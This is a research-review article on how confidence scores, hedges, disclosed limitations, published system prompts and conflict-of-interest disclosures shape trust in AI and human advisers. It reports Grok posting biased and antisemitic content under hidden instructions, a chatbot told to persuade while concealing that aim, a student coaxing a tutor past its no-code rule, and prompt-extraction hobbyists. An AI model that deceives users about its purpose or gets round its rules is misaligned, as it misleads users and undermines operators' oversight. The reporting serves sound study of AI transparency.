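| None | 79.0% |
| A statement, made at the start, that the AI is right 80% of the time | 79.6% |
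| The AI's confidence in the prediction | 82.5% |
| The AI's accuracy for similar people | 81.5% |

Only the last two groups did significantly better than people working alone, and the elaborate figure from the decision tree was no more useful than an ordinary confidence score. Even the best group made only one more correct prediction in 40 than someone who always followed the AI.

Although the averages were modest, there were large changes in when people followed the AI. Compared with showing predictions alone, adding the statement about overall accuracy raised the odds that people followed the AI by about a third, whether it was right or wrong, although the increase for wrong predictions was not statistically significant. The case-by-case figures roughly doubled the odds that people followed the AI when it was right.

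Behzad and colleagues also arranged for the figures to be low on four of the AI's eight mistakes and misleadingly high on the other four. On the mistakes with low figures, confidence scores reduced the odds that people followed the AI by 39%, and accuracy for similar people reduced them by 45%. On those with high figures, confidence scores nearly tripled the odds, and accuracy for similar people nearly doubled them. Over all eight mistakes, neither figure significantly reduced over-reliance. People scored higher mainly because they followed correct predictions more often.

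Behzad and colleagues conclude that showing participants the system's accuracy for similar people produced slightly better calibration than showing them confidence scores, but the differences between the two groups were not significant. Participants also learned after every decision whether they had been right, which ordinary users rarely do.

### A weakness that users cannot locate

The skin-lesion study by Ventura and colleagues tested what happens when users learn of a weakness but not which cases it affects. In October 2025 they showed 418 British adults 15 images of skin lesions each. For every image, an AI system gave the likelihood of melanoma, a form of skin cancer, and a reliability score based on how closely the image resembled the AI's training images. A coloured map showed which areas of the image had most influenced the prediction. For each case, participants rated their trust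 in the prediction, its trustworthiness and its probable accuracy from 0 to 100.

Participants had first read one of five introductions, which all explained the AI but differed in their examples:

- no examples;
- two confident predictions;
- two unconfident predictions;
- one confident and one unconfident prediction;
- one of each, with a demonstration that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening an image could greatly change the AI's prediction, even though the lesion was the same.

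Ventura and colleagues call the last of these the limitation condition. They also divided participants among five sets of 15 cases that had different mixes of correct and incorrect predictions.

The group that learned about the limitation trusted individual predictions more, with an average rating of 73.1, compared with 66.8 in the group without examples. The researchers combined the ratings of trust and trustworthiness because they were almost identical. The group that learned about the limitation also estimated the AI's accuracy to be about six points higher. Both differences remained significant after the researchers adjusted for factors such as participants' general propensity to trust AI (p = 0.027 and p = 0.013). The examples had little effect on their own, and whether they showed confident or unconfident predictions made no significant difference.

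A 30-item questionnaire after the task measured trust in the system as a whole. On a scale from 0 to 100, the limitation group scored about seven points higher than the group without examples, but after adjustment the gap shrank to four points and was no longer significant (p = 0.115). Differences between the groups before they read an introduction probably explain part of the original gap.

Ventura and colleagues measured calibration by how far participants' ratings were from six benchmarks of the AI's performance, including its overall accuracy and the share of melanomas it detected in the cases that a participant saw. After adjustment, the limitation group and the group without examples differed on three of the six benchmarks for trust in individual predictions, four for estimated accuracy and none for overall trust.

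The paper presents this as partial support for disclosing limitations. However, the result depends on the choice of benchmark, because a group that gives higher ratings will be closer to benchmarks above those ratings and further from benchmarks below them. A closer average also doesn't show that people could tell the AI's good predictions from its bad ones.

The cases that participants saw mattered more than the introduction they read. On average across the benchmarks, the set of cases explained about 31% of the variation in the calibration of trust in individual predictions and 33% for estimated accuracy. The introductions explained only another 3%. These figures probably exaggerate the difference, because most of the benchmarks also depended on the set of cases. If everyone had rated every prediction at 70, calibration would still have varied between sets. The cases explained 6% to 7%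 of the variation in the ratings themselves, and the introductions explained about 5%.

Calibration also showed no sign of improving over the 15 cases. Participants never learned the correct diagnoses, so they had little chance to find out which predictions to trust.

The weak effect of the limitation condition is unsurprising, because participants learned that small distortions could mislead the AI but not which of their 15 images would be affected. The reliability scores gave some guidance on individual cases, but all five groups saw them. The study also measured only ratings and never had participants choose between the AI's judgement and their own, so it can't show whether any of the introductions led to more appropriate reliance.

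### "I'm not sure, but"

A chatbot can express uncertainty in the answer itself by hedging. In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Three of the four groups saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, and the fourth saw no AI answers. The researchers had adapted the answers from ones Microsoft's Copilot gave in July 2023, and half were wrong. The first group saw no hedges. The second saw a first-person hedge, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems", in half the answers, and the third saw an impersonal one, such as "It's not clear, but it seems like", in half. Everyone could use other sources, including their own internet searches.

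People's accuracy was 63.9% when the AI's answers were unhedged, 72.8% with first-person hedges and 67.9% with impersonal ones. Only first-person hedges improved accuracy significantly over unhedged answers, but the two hedged groups did not differ significantly, so this doesn't establish that first-person wording is better. Impersonal hedges had the clearer effect on individual answers, reducing agreement with the AI from 84.7% to 70.9%. The fall with first-person hedges, from 79.5% to 73.4%, was not significant.

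The researchers had placed the hedges at random, so wrong answers were no more likely to be hedged than right ones. The next table shows how often people answered correctly when the AI was right and when it was wrong.

| What people saw | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI answers | 77.9% | 64.7% |
| AI answers, no hedges in the group | 88.5% | 33.0% |
| First-person group, unhedged answers | 92.2% | 43.6% |
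| First-person group, hedged answers | 89.2% | 52.0% |
| Impersonal group, unhedged answers | 94.8% | 32.8% |
| Impersonal group, hedged answers | 83.1% | 48.0% |

Hedges made people somewhat less accurate when the AI was right, but improved their accuracy by more when it was wrong. Because the hedges were random, people could not have used them to identify wrong answers, but the hedges may have prompted people to check. On a typical question, 19% of people who saw unhedged AI answers reported doing their own internet search, compared with 93% of those without AI. In the first-person group, the share who reported searching rose from 23% for unhedged answers to 34% for hedged ones.

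People working without AI were also right 74.2% of the time, compared with 50% for the AI. Under these conditions, the inequality implies that even an arbitrary reason to ignore the AI would help. If the system had been right 90% of the time, random hedges would probably have reduced accuracy, unless people looked up the hedged answers and usually found the right ones.

Users may also need to understand what a hedge means. When asked why the AI expressed uncertainty, 102 of the 186 people in the hedged groups said it had been unable to answer the question, for instance because it had found conflicting information. A few thought the hedges were meant to avoid liability, make the AI seem more human or comply with restrictions on medical advice. People who see a hedge as a legal formality have little reason to check the answer. First-person wording may have made the source of the problem clearer,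 since 21% of the group that saw it attributed the uncertainty to the AI's limitations, compared with 7% of the group that saw impersonal wording.

The first-person hedges, which most clearly improved accuracy, also made people less willing to use the system again. On a five-point scale, intention to use it was 2.91 with first-person hedges, 3.25 without hedges and 3.36 with impersonal ones. Beliefs about its trustworthiness hardly differed.

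### Confidence that fits the answer

Other researchers have varied the accuracy of the confidence signal. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles, each with five possible answers. The test had the usual two stages, and a simulated AI labelled each suggestion as high, medium or low confidence. The AI was right on half the puzzles, while people in a pilot study got about 26% right.

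The AI's confidence label was suitable on eight puzzles, showing high confidence in a right answer or low confidence in a wrong one. It was reversed on seven puzzles and showed medium confidence on the other five. Accuracy rose by 20 percentage points with suitable labels and by only 2 with reversed ones. The study's own index of appropriate reliance was 0.47 with suitable labels and 0.25 with reversed ones.

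Reversed confidence labels led people both to accept wrong suggestions and to reject right ones. People were more likely to abandon a right answer when the AI confidently suggested a wrong one. When people had started with a wrong answer and the AI suggested the right one with low confidence, they rejected the suggestion far more often than they accepted it. When the AI expressed high confidence in a correct suggestion, they accepted it more often than they rejected it.

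The difference between 20 points and 2 is probably larger than a real improvement in confidence scores would produce. The reversed labels were worse than random, because they pointed people away from correct answers and towards incorrect ones. The two conditions also used different puzzles, which everyone saw in the same order, so the puzzles may explain some of the difference.

Participants seemed to barely notice how good the labels were. On a four-point scale, they rated the AI's advice slightly more useful when the label suited it (2.21) than when it did not (2.09). The difference between high-confidence advice (2.48) and low-confidence advice (1.87) was much larger.

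A confidence score can be well calibrated and still not be useful. An AI that is right 80% of the time and labels every answer "80% sure" is perfectly calibrated, but its scores can't help anybody choose between answers. To be useful, a score must also be higher on right answers than on wrong ones. Fregosi and colleagues relate this property to what cognitive psychologists call metacognitive sensitivity. Their suitable labels had it, and their reversed labels did not. It matters for a confidence score in the same way that the ratio *s*/*f* matters for a flag.

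Making an AI appear more confident than it was sometimes improved people's decisions, according to work by Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022) cited by Fregosi and colleagues. People who give too little weight to probabilities may respond better to exaggerated ones. But a developer would need to know how users misread the scores, and exaggeration would be risky for anyone who took the scores literally.

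Chatbots usually convey confidence through the wording of their explanations. Steyvers and colleagues (2025) studied the gap between a language model's internal confidence in its answers and what users think it knows. Blanchard and colleagues report that users' confidence tracked the model's accuracy more closely when the wording of explanations matched the model's internal confidence. This suggests that a model's internal confidence may contain useful information about its uncertainty that its ordinary answers don't convey. However, the result concerns users' confidence, which can become more accurate without leading to better decisions.

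### Users who know that the confidence is wrong

If confidence scores are inaccurate, one remedy is to tell users so. *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tested this in two experiments with 126 people each. Participants identified photographs as showing New York, Chicago or San Francisco, first alone and then with advice from a simulated AI. The AI was right 70% of the time for all participants, slightly more often than people working alone (65%). The average confidence it displayed was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the participant.

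In the first experiment, participants did ten practice tasks and received no information about the quality of the confidence scores. Only 29% of those with the underconfident AI recognised that it was underconfident, and only 26% of those with the overconfident AI recognised that it was overconfident. Most thought the scores were about right.

Before the practice tasks in the second experiment, participants read whether the AI was underconfident, well calibrated or overconfident, and what that meant. After each practice task they learned whether they had been right, and at the end, how accurate the AI had been. About three quarters then recognised the AI's underconfidence or overconfidence. All participants went on to complete 30 more tasks without feedback.

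The table below shows the results of those 30 tasks. Li and colleagues call under-reliance "disuse" and over-reliance "misuse". The last column shows how much the AI's advice improved people's accuracy.

| AI's average confidence | Information about confidence | Disuse | Misuse | Gain in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (underconfident) | No | 83% | 30% | 6.5 |
| 60% (underconfident) | Yes | 80% | 32% | 7.0 |
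| 70% (well calibrated) | No | 73% | 28% | 11.9 |
| 70% (well calibrated) | Yes | 73% | 29% | 12.5 |
| 80% (overconfident) | No | 73% | 41% | 7.2 |
| 80% (overconfident) | Yes | 80% | 32% | 8.0 |

For the overconfident AI, the information had much the same effect as a general warning. It significantly reduced misuse but significantly increased disuse, and the small improvement in the accuracy gain was not significant.

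People who learn that an AI is underconfident, meaning more accurate than it claims, should rely on it more. When participants learned this, disuse fell only from 83% to 80%, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.218), and the accuracy gain barely changed. Yet their trust in the accuracy of the AI's predictions fell from 4.99 to 4.42.

Participants apparently treated a fault in the confidence scores as a fault in the whole system. Among those who received the information, people who trusted the confidence scores less also tended to trust the predictions less (a correlation of 0.65). Li and colleagues suggest that people judge an AI as they would a coworker, and may take a lack of confidence for a lack of skill. Lee and See would call this poor specificity, because distrust of one function spread to another. The second experiment can't separate the effect of the statement from that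 of the feedback, because everyone in it received both.

The explanation was accurate, and most participants understood it well enough to name the fault in the scores. Using it was harder, because they had to estimate how much to adjust each score and then compare the result with their own chance of being right. The developer is better placed to adjust the scores. If answers shown with 60% confidence are right 70% of the time, the system can display 70% instead. In these experiments, people with accurate scores gained about 12 points from the AI's advice, while those with inaccurate scores and an explanation of the fault gained 7 or 8.

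Li and colleagues therefore see better calibration as the fundamental solution, and support telling users that confidence scores are inaccurate until developers achieve it. Adjusting the scores could also make known weaknesses easier for users to act on. A developer who knows that a system confuses two species of woodpecker could lower the confidence it displays whenever it identifies either one, and name the other as the likely alternative.

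## What changes when a chatbot's instructions and purpose are revealed?

Users can learn from warnings, known weaknesses and confidence scores how well a system performs, but not what its operator wants it to do. Operators usually set that out in the system prompt, ordinary text that the model processes together with the user's messages. Neumann, Pi and Singh (2026), in *Who Controls the Conversation?*, describe which instructions should take priority when they conflict. The system prompt comes first, followed by the user's messages, the model's own output, and material from tools such as web search. If the system prompt forbids copyrighted content and a user asks for a picture of Mario and Luigi, the model should refuse. The ranking also protects users, because the model should ignore a web page that contains a command to email the conversation to a stranger.

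Neumann and colleagues collected 1,309 system prompts, some that companies had published and many more that users had shared or extracted. The prompts covered the chatbot's role and tone, its safety rules, the tools it could use and the values it should express. The nine that Anthropic had published were long, averaging nearly 12,000 characters.

Users can't reliably discover a chatbot's instructions by asking about them, because the instructions also affect how it answers. Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure by Design*, asked six models whether they were AI. Under an ordinary "helpful assistant" prompt, most of them almost always answered yes. When the prompt gave them a simple human persona, most answered yes less than half the time.

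### What happened to Grok

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, answers questions publicly on Musk's social network X, so people quickly notice when its behaviour changes. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) describes several such changes. In February 2025, users who asked Grok to show its reasoning found an instruction to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. An xAI engineer blamed an employee, and the company removed the instruction. In May, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies about baseball and taxes. xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" of Grok's prompt and promised to publish its prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code.

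In early July, xAI told Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased, and not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims if they were well substantiated. Users soon complained that its answers had moved to the right. *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) quotes an outside programmer, Lucas Hansen, on the cause, but no insiders or leaked documents. Hansen attributed the shift to the new prompt and explained that editing a prompt can change a chatbot's behaviour quickly, without a full update of the model. By 8 July, Grok was also praising Hitler and posting antisemitic stereotypes, according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). xAI deleted the "politically incorrect" line that day.

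xAI later blamed different lines in Grok's instructions. In a statement quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), the company said an update had accidentally restored old instructions for 16 hours. One told Grok not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct", and another told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering. xAI said it had identified the harmful lines through experiments.

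Grok's July instructions were therefore only partly hidden. Anyone could read the published prompt on GitHub, although few X users would have thought to look. But if xAI's account is right, even a careful reader could have blamed the wrong line, because Grok was also following instructions the company thought it had retired.

The effects on political answers were also hard to predict from the wording of the instructions. The New York Times put questions from an ideology survey to Grok's models. FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025) reports that by 11 July, xAI's updates had moved the answers to the right on more than half the questions, particularly those about government and the economy, but to the left on about a third, mostly those about social issues.

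A user who asked Grok about gender twice in the same week could have received contradictory answers. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* reports that Grok said on 8 July that there were "potentially infinite" genders, and by 11 July was calling that idea "subjective fluff". The user could not have learned from the second answer that xAI had changed Grok's instructions in between.

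### Why operators keep prompts secret

Most companies keep their system prompts confidential, and many instruct the chatbot not to reveal them. Neumann and colleagues accept that confidentiality can serve legitimate purposes. A published prompt may help attackers write messages that override it or show users how to get around a safety rule. Competitors can also copy wording a company considers its own.

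But secrecy is only a partial defence. Online communities extract prompts as a hobby, and the most popular collection that Neumann and colleagues used had nearly 66,000 stars (a kind of bookmark) on GitHub. A determined attacker may therefore find a prompt that ordinary users never see. The security argument also applies mainly to the exact wording. A company could say that its shopping assistant favours its own products without revealing the text that makes it do so.

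Neumann and colleagues surveyed 109 people about what they would want to know. After seeing examples of real prompts, 68% definitely wanted some transparency, 21% said it depended on the situation, and 11% didn't want any. Those who said it depended mentioned medical, legal and financial advice, and occasions when the chatbot had refused a harmless request. Respondents worried about bias in particular, and some suspected that companies would use prompts to push their own agenda.

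Some 73% of respondents considered security risks a valid objection to publishing prompts, and 57% said the same of misuse. Respondents disagreed about what a company should show. The full prompt was the most popular choice (27%), followed by a summary (23%). People tended to prefer a summary at the start of a new chat and the full text in a settings menu.

The survey is small, and its respondents were unusually familiar with AI, since 44% used it at least daily and only 12% had not known that system prompts existed. What respondents said they wanted may also differ from what they would read. Their most common reason for wanting transparency was to feel confident that the system was open about how it worked. A disclosure could give people that feeling without helping them judge the system's answers.

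### One chatbot, three disclosures

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, measured how disclosing a chatbot's purpose affects people's opinions. In late July 2026 they recruited 1,500 British adults and gave each of them one of 60 policy proposals. Participants rated their support from 0 to 100, exchanged two to six messages with a chatbot, and rated their support again. The researchers presented the conversation as outreach from a campaign promoting the policy.

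The chatbot ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra. Its system prompt instructed it to persuade the user with facts, evidence and expert opinion, and not to reveal this goal. The prompt was the same for every participant, and the chatbot had no information about which disclosure each had seen.

One group saw no disclosure. Before the conversation, a second group saw a card with the European Commission's "AI generated" badge and a statement that the chatbot was not a person. A banner repeated the message throughout the chat. The third group saw the same card with three additions: a highlighted statement that the chatbot had been instructed to change their opinion and hide this aim, the relevant part of the system prompt word for word, and a note on the kinds of evidence the chatbot would use. Their banner also mentioned the instruction to change their opinion.

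| Disclosure | Participants | Average rise in support (points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 509 | 12.6 |
| "AI" label | 494 | 13.1 |
| "AI" label, purpose and instructions | 497 | 6.3 |

The label made essentially no difference. After adjustment for people's initial support, the first two groups differed by less than a tenth of a point, and the experiment was large enough to rule out an effect of more than 3.7 points either way. The label also didn't change how warmly people felt towards the chatbot or how manipulative they found it. In the group that saw only the label, 98% remembered it afterwards, so people had not overlooked it.

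The label failed because it told people something they already knew. When the researchers asked participants whom they had been talking to, 98% to 99% of each group said an AI chatbot, including the group that had seen no label. Almost 30% of that group remembered seeing one.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr cite two earlier experiments with similar results. Gallegos and colleagues (2026) found that labelling written messages as AI-generated didn't make them less persuasive. Boissin and colleagues (2025) found that a conversation was about equally persuasive whether people believed they were talking to an AI or a human. A label might be more useful in a social media feed or on the telephone, where people may not know they are dealing with an AI. But when people are obviously talking to a chatbot, the "this is AI" notice that the EU's AI Act has required since 2 August 2026 is unlikely to protect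 them from persuasion.

Disclosing the chatbot's purpose and instructions, by contrast, roughly halved its influence. The estimated reduction was 6.8 points compared with the label alone, give or take about 2.4 points. The estimates showed a reduction for all 60 issues, but this is slightly weaker evidence of consistency than it seems, because the statistical method pulls each issue's estimate towards the overall average. The reduction was about as large among the less persuadable issues as among the more persuadable ones.

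People who knew the chatbot's purpose also argued with it more and reported looking harder for flaws in its arguments. In the chat, 15.5% of them openly disagreed at least once, about twice the share in either of the other groups. As a group, they didn't become significantly angrier or leave sooner, and they wrote slightly more messages than the group without a disclosure. A real campaign might lose more of its audience, because participants had to complete at least two exchanges, while most people can ignore an unwanted chatbot.

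### The price to the campaign

Learning the chatbot's purpose also made people view the campaign behind it less favourably. Compared with people who saw only the label, they rated the campaign's methods as less acceptable, by 0.34 points on a seven-point scale. They also agreed more, by 0.35 points, with criticism of organisations that use this approach, for example that they are untrustworthy or should face public accountability. The label alone had no such effect.

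These shifts are modest, but they give a campaign reason not to reveal its chatbot's instructions and purpose, since doing so would make the chatbot less persuasive and damage the campaign's reputation. If the campaign only had to identify the chatbot as an AI, it would lose almost nothing.

However, the experiment may overstate how much a campaign loses by being candid. The card revealed both that the chatbot was trying to persuade people and that it had been told to hide this. A campaign that announced its aim would not need to tell its chatbot to hide it, and people might judge it less harshly. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr disclosed both facts together, so they can't separate their effects. Their result is therefore better evidence of what a campaign risks if someone exposes its hidden instructions than of what it would lose by volunteering its purpose.

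### Is less persuasion better judgement?

A smaller change of opinion isn't necessarily wiser, because people who resisted the chatbot were mostly resisting true statements. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr used an automated system to check the chatbot's 12,681 factual claims, and it rated 95.7% of them as accurate. In earlier research, ratings by this method correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers.

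They still had a good reason to be more cautious. Suppose ten true findings bear on a policy, five in favour and five against. A neutral adviser who picked five at random would pick all five favourable ones only once in 252 times, so hearing five favourable findings from that adviser would be strong evidence that most of the findings support the policy. An advocate could pick those five every time, so the same true statements are much weaker evidence when they come from an advocate. A listener can allow for this only by knowing the speaker's purpose.

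Some discount was therefore reasonable, but nobody knows how large it should have been. Participants also learned things from the chatbot, so dismissing everything it said would have been no better than accepting everything. The right change in support might have been 12 points for one policy and nothing for another. Researchers can't calculate switching and holding ratios for policy opinions because there are no correct answers to compare them with.

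Researchers could test whether disclosing a chatbot's purpose helps people discount the right arguments. One chatbot might argue from sound evidence and another from weak or misleading evidence, with the same disclosure for both. If the disclosure reduced the second chatbot's influence more than the first's, people would be using it to tell good arguments from bad ones. If it reduced both equally, it would be working as a general warning. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested only one chatbot, which was mostly accurate, so their experiment shows that people became more resistant to persuasion but not that they became better judges. The rise in counterarguing is a hopeful sign, although people can argue against good points as well as bad ones.

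### A tutor that showed its instructions

Revealing a prompt has different effects when the operator isn't trying to influence anyone's opinion. In *Disclosures & Disclaimers*, a classroom study that preceded the LSAT experiment, Bo, Kumar and colleagues (2024) gave a tutor based on GPT-4, then a leading model, to 199 university students in Canada who were taking a computer science course on databases. The students' marks on the assignment counted as a bonus towards their grade.

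Before using the tutor, a third of the students saw its full system prompt, which described how the tutor should guide them, what the assignment covered and which topics were off limits. Another third saw a short summary of its goals and restrictions, which were to offer hints and explanations but no code or direct solutions. The rest read an unrelated text about education. Everyone had to stay on the page for at least 20 seconds. Independently of which text they saw, half the students had a tutor that ended its replies with a disclaimer, such as a reminder to verify the information.

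The students answered a difficult multiple-choice question alone, then revised their answer with the tutor's help, which was often bad. On average, their scores fell by 0.10 out of 1, while their confidence in their answers rose by 0.94 on a seven-point scale.

Neither the full prompt nor the summary protected students' marks, and all three groups changed about the same number of answers. But students who saw the full prompt gained less confidence than those who saw neither disclosure, which was appropriate given how little the tutor had helped. Bo and colleagues don't know why this happened, and it was one significant result among many comparisons. Even if the effect is real, it left these students less sure of their answers but no better at finding the mistakes.

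Telling students what the tutor was supposed to do also seems to have raised expectations that the tutor then failed to meet. Students who saw the prompt or the summary raised their rating of how helpful the tutor would be by 0.36 points, compared with 0.03 for the others. After using it, they lowered their rating by 1.28 points, compared with 0.83 (p = 0.05). Over the whole session, ratings fell by roughly 0.9 points with a disclosure and 0.8 without one.

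Seeing the full prompt made students less likely to begin by pasting in the assignment question and more likely to put it in their own words. Students in both disclosure groups also sent slightly more off-topic first messages, a category that included attempts to break the tutor's rules. One student who had seen the full prompt reported getting the tutor to write code, which the rules forbade. This is a small example of the risk that companies cite when they keep their prompts secret.

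The results for the disclaimer were more promising but not conclusive. Students who saw it lost 0.05 of a mark, compared with 0.14 for those who didn't (p = 0.06), and wrote longer messages to the tutor. Bo and colleagues recommend disclaimers as an easy way to reduce over-reliance. However, the tutor's advice on this question did more harm than good on average, so the experiment can't show whether the disclaimer would also have made students less likely to follow good advice.

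### Information that people can use

Students learned from the prompt what the tutor was for, but the prompt contained nothing about the mistakes that were costing them marks, including how often the tutor got database questions wrong. When Bo and colleagues asked what else they would have liked to know, students requested accuracy figures, a confidence percentage for each answer, links to the course material, reports of errors other students had found, and examples of effective questions. One student who saw the full prompt called it "almost too much" information.

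A disclosure is more likely to help when people learn something new from it that they can act on. People already knew what the "AI" label disclosed, and they could do little with the tutor's prompt. The persuasive chatbot's purpose was new to them, and they could act on it because most people know how to treat a speaker who is trying to convince them. They don't need to understand how a language model works or know which of its claims are false.

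This suggests that publishing the full prompt is often not enough for ordinary users. In the persuasion experiment, the prompt appeared below a highlighted sentence explaining what it meant for the reader. Grok's users got no such explanation with the text on GitHub. The full wording is more useful to journalists and researchers, who can compare versions and test their effects. Respondents in Neumann and colleagues' survey preferred a summary at the start of a chat and the full text in the settings, which would suit both audiences.

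Either version helps only if it is true and complete. A company that writes its own statement of purpose can leave out what users would most object to, such as a commission on sales. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr therefore argue that such disclosures should be binding and that outsiders should be able to audit them.

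## Can admitting limits make people trust too much?

In some experiments, admitting a limit has made people trust a system or an adviser more than they should, even though companies often expect such admissions to reduce trust.

The best-known example involves a machine much simpler than a chatbot. *The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003) describes three studies with students at Cameron University in Oklahoma. The students looked at slides of terrain at Fort Sill, an army base, and said whether a camouflaged soldier was present. An automated aid also gave an answer for each slide. At first the students considered the aid trustworthy and reliable, but after seeing it make mistakes, they distrusted even reliable aids.

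An explanation prevented this loss of trust. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a review of research on explanations, reports that the researchers told students the aid might err because the shading of a tree can look human. Students given this explanation trusted and relied on the aid more, "even when the trust was unwarranted".

The explanation stopped students from rejecting good advice from a reliable aid, but it also encouraged them to accept bad advice from an unreliable one. It had both effects because it covered why an aid makes mistakes but not how often. The same explanation would be true of an aid that mistakes a shadow for a soldier on 5 slides in 100 and of one that does so on 40.

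In a recent parallel, the skin-lesion study by Ventura and colleagues, people who learned that slight distortions could mislead the AI trusted its individual predictions more. By contrast, Cabrera and colleagues' descriptions, which included accuracy figures, did not significantly change trust. Perhaps learning what causes an AI's errors reassures people only when no error rate is given, but the two experiments differ in too many other ways to settle this.

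### Coins in a jar

Most research on admissions that backfire concerns human advisers with a conflict of interest, such as a doctor who earns a fee for enrolling patients in a drug trial. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) tested whether disclosing the conflict protects the person receiving the advice. Cain's dissertation, which has the same title, reports the experiment in full.

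The researchers assigned 147 students at Carnegie Mellon University to be advisers or estimators. Each of six jars held between $10.01 and $27.06 in coins. Advisers examined each jar closely, knew its value lay between $10 and $30, and wrote down a suggested value. Estimators read the suggestion, saw the jar for about ten seconds from three feet away, and made their own estimate, which earned them up to $5 if it was accurate.

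Some advisers also earned more when the estimator was accurate, and a note on their report disclosed this. The others earned more when the estimator guessed too high, up to $5.50 for an overestimate of more than $5. Half of the groups with this conflict of interest saw no mention of it. In the other half, the estimator saw a note disclosing it in large bold type under the adviser's suggestion.

| Average per jar | Shared interest | Hidden conflict | Disclosed conflict |
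|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's estimate | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |
| Adviser's earnings | $1.69 | $1.50 | $1.86 |

Disclosing the conflict raised the average suggestion by $4.00, but estimators discounted the suggestions by only about $2.70 more. Their average estimate was $3.35 below the average suggestion when the conflict was hidden and $6.02 below it when the conflict was disclosed. Their errors grew significantly, and their earnings fell (p = 0.052).

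These figures are better evidence about advisers than about estimators. The jars were worth $18.16 on average, and estimators who knew of the conflict guessed $18.14 on average, so as a group they did not guess too high. Their larger errors may have come from disagreement about how much to discount the advice, although their estimates were not significantly more spread out. Cain also points out that people tended to undervalue the jars, so inflated advice was sometimes closer to the true value by accident.

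A second experiment, with 261 people and four houses near the university, avoided this problem. Advisers knew the prices of comparable homes, kept the same estimator for all four houses, and wrote out the disclosure by hand. The houses had sold for about $190,000 on average. Advisers suggested about $204,000 when they shared the estimator's interest, $236,000 when they had a hidden conflict, and $255,000 when they disclosed it. Loewenstein, Cain and Sah (2011) report in *The Limits of Transparency* that estimators discounted the advice significantly more after a disclosure this time, but still earned less than when the conflict was hidden.

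In a later replication of the house experiment, disclosure again made the advice more biased. It had little or no clear effect on estimators' accuracy or on how much they discounted the advice, but the combined results of both experiments showed that disclosure cost them money.

People discount too little partly because a number is hard to ignore once they have seen it. Cain and Moore asked 112 students to estimate quantities such as the population of the United States, then 281 million, after suggesting an answer that was 50% too high or too low. Some students read that the suggestion came from someone trying to make them answer too high, or too low. Others read that it was random, or that its source might have had a motive. The suggestions strongly influenced students' answers, and none of the warnings made a significant difference.

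### Distrusted advice that people follow anyway

Disclosure can also make people follow advice that they trust less. Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, in *The Burden of Disclosure* (2013), recruited 240 members of the public in Pittsburgh and paired each adviser with a stranger who had to pick one of two dice, each with its own list of prizes. Die A was clearly better. In a pilot test, 98% of people preferred it, and they would have paid about $30 for all its prizes, compared with $11 for die B's.

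Advisers with no conflict recommended die A 93% of the time, and 93% of their choosers took it. The other advisers won a roll of their own only if the chooser picked die B. Most of them recommended B, including 88% of those who had to disclose their interest and 77% of those who had to hide it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Among choosers who received this bad advice, 81% followed it when the adviser disclosed the conflict, compared with 53% when the adviser hid it.

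People who knew about the adviser's conflict of interest trusted the advice less and were less pleased with their choice, but they felt more pressure to help the adviser and more uncomfortable about refusing. Sah and colleagues call this the panhandler effect, because the disclosure works as a request for a favour. *Insinuation anxiety*, a later paper by the same researchers, adds that people hesitate to reject advice after a disclosure because rejecting it might imply that the adviser is corrupt.

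The pressure to comply was weaker when the adviser was less involved. In further experiments, 84% of choosers followed the bad advice when the adviser disclosed the conflict in person, but only 52% did when they learned of it from someone else. Trust was similar in both groups. When choosers could change their minds after the adviser had left, the share following the bad advice fell from 88% to 50%.

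Disclosure by the adviser therefore lowered trust in people who deserved less of it, while making reliance on them worse.

### Which of these effects apply to AI?

Admitting limits could increase misplaced trust or reliance in three ways. People may read the admission as a sign of honesty, an explanation may make errors seem understood, or an adviser may feel free to exaggerate after giving a warning. Social pressure is a separate problem because it can make people rely on an adviser more even as they trust it less.

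Some evidence from studies of people supports the first mechanism. Cain cites research by Mercer (2005) in which managers who forecast poor earnings gained credibility, at least in the short term. Loewenstein and colleagues note that patients may see a doctor's disclosure as a sign of honesty, or see drug company payments to the doctor as a sign of professional standing. *Conflict of interest disclosure as an expertise cue* (Sah, Malaviya and Thompson, 2018) found that disclosing sponsorship could increase trust in a blogger, particularly when readers gave the disclosure little thought.

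Admitting bias can increase the influence of a professional's advice. Sah, Fagerlin and Ubel (2016) studied more than 250 consultations in which surgeons told men they had prostate cancer that had not spread. Of the patients whose surgeons mentioned their own bias towards surgery, 71% later chose surgery, compared with 26% of the others. Surgeons who mention their bias may differ in other ways, but in a randomized experiment with video clips, the admission raised the share of viewers who chose surgery from 65% to 74%. Viewers who heard it had more confidence in the surgeon's expertise, so the admission seems to work more by making surgeons appear skilled than by making them appear honest.

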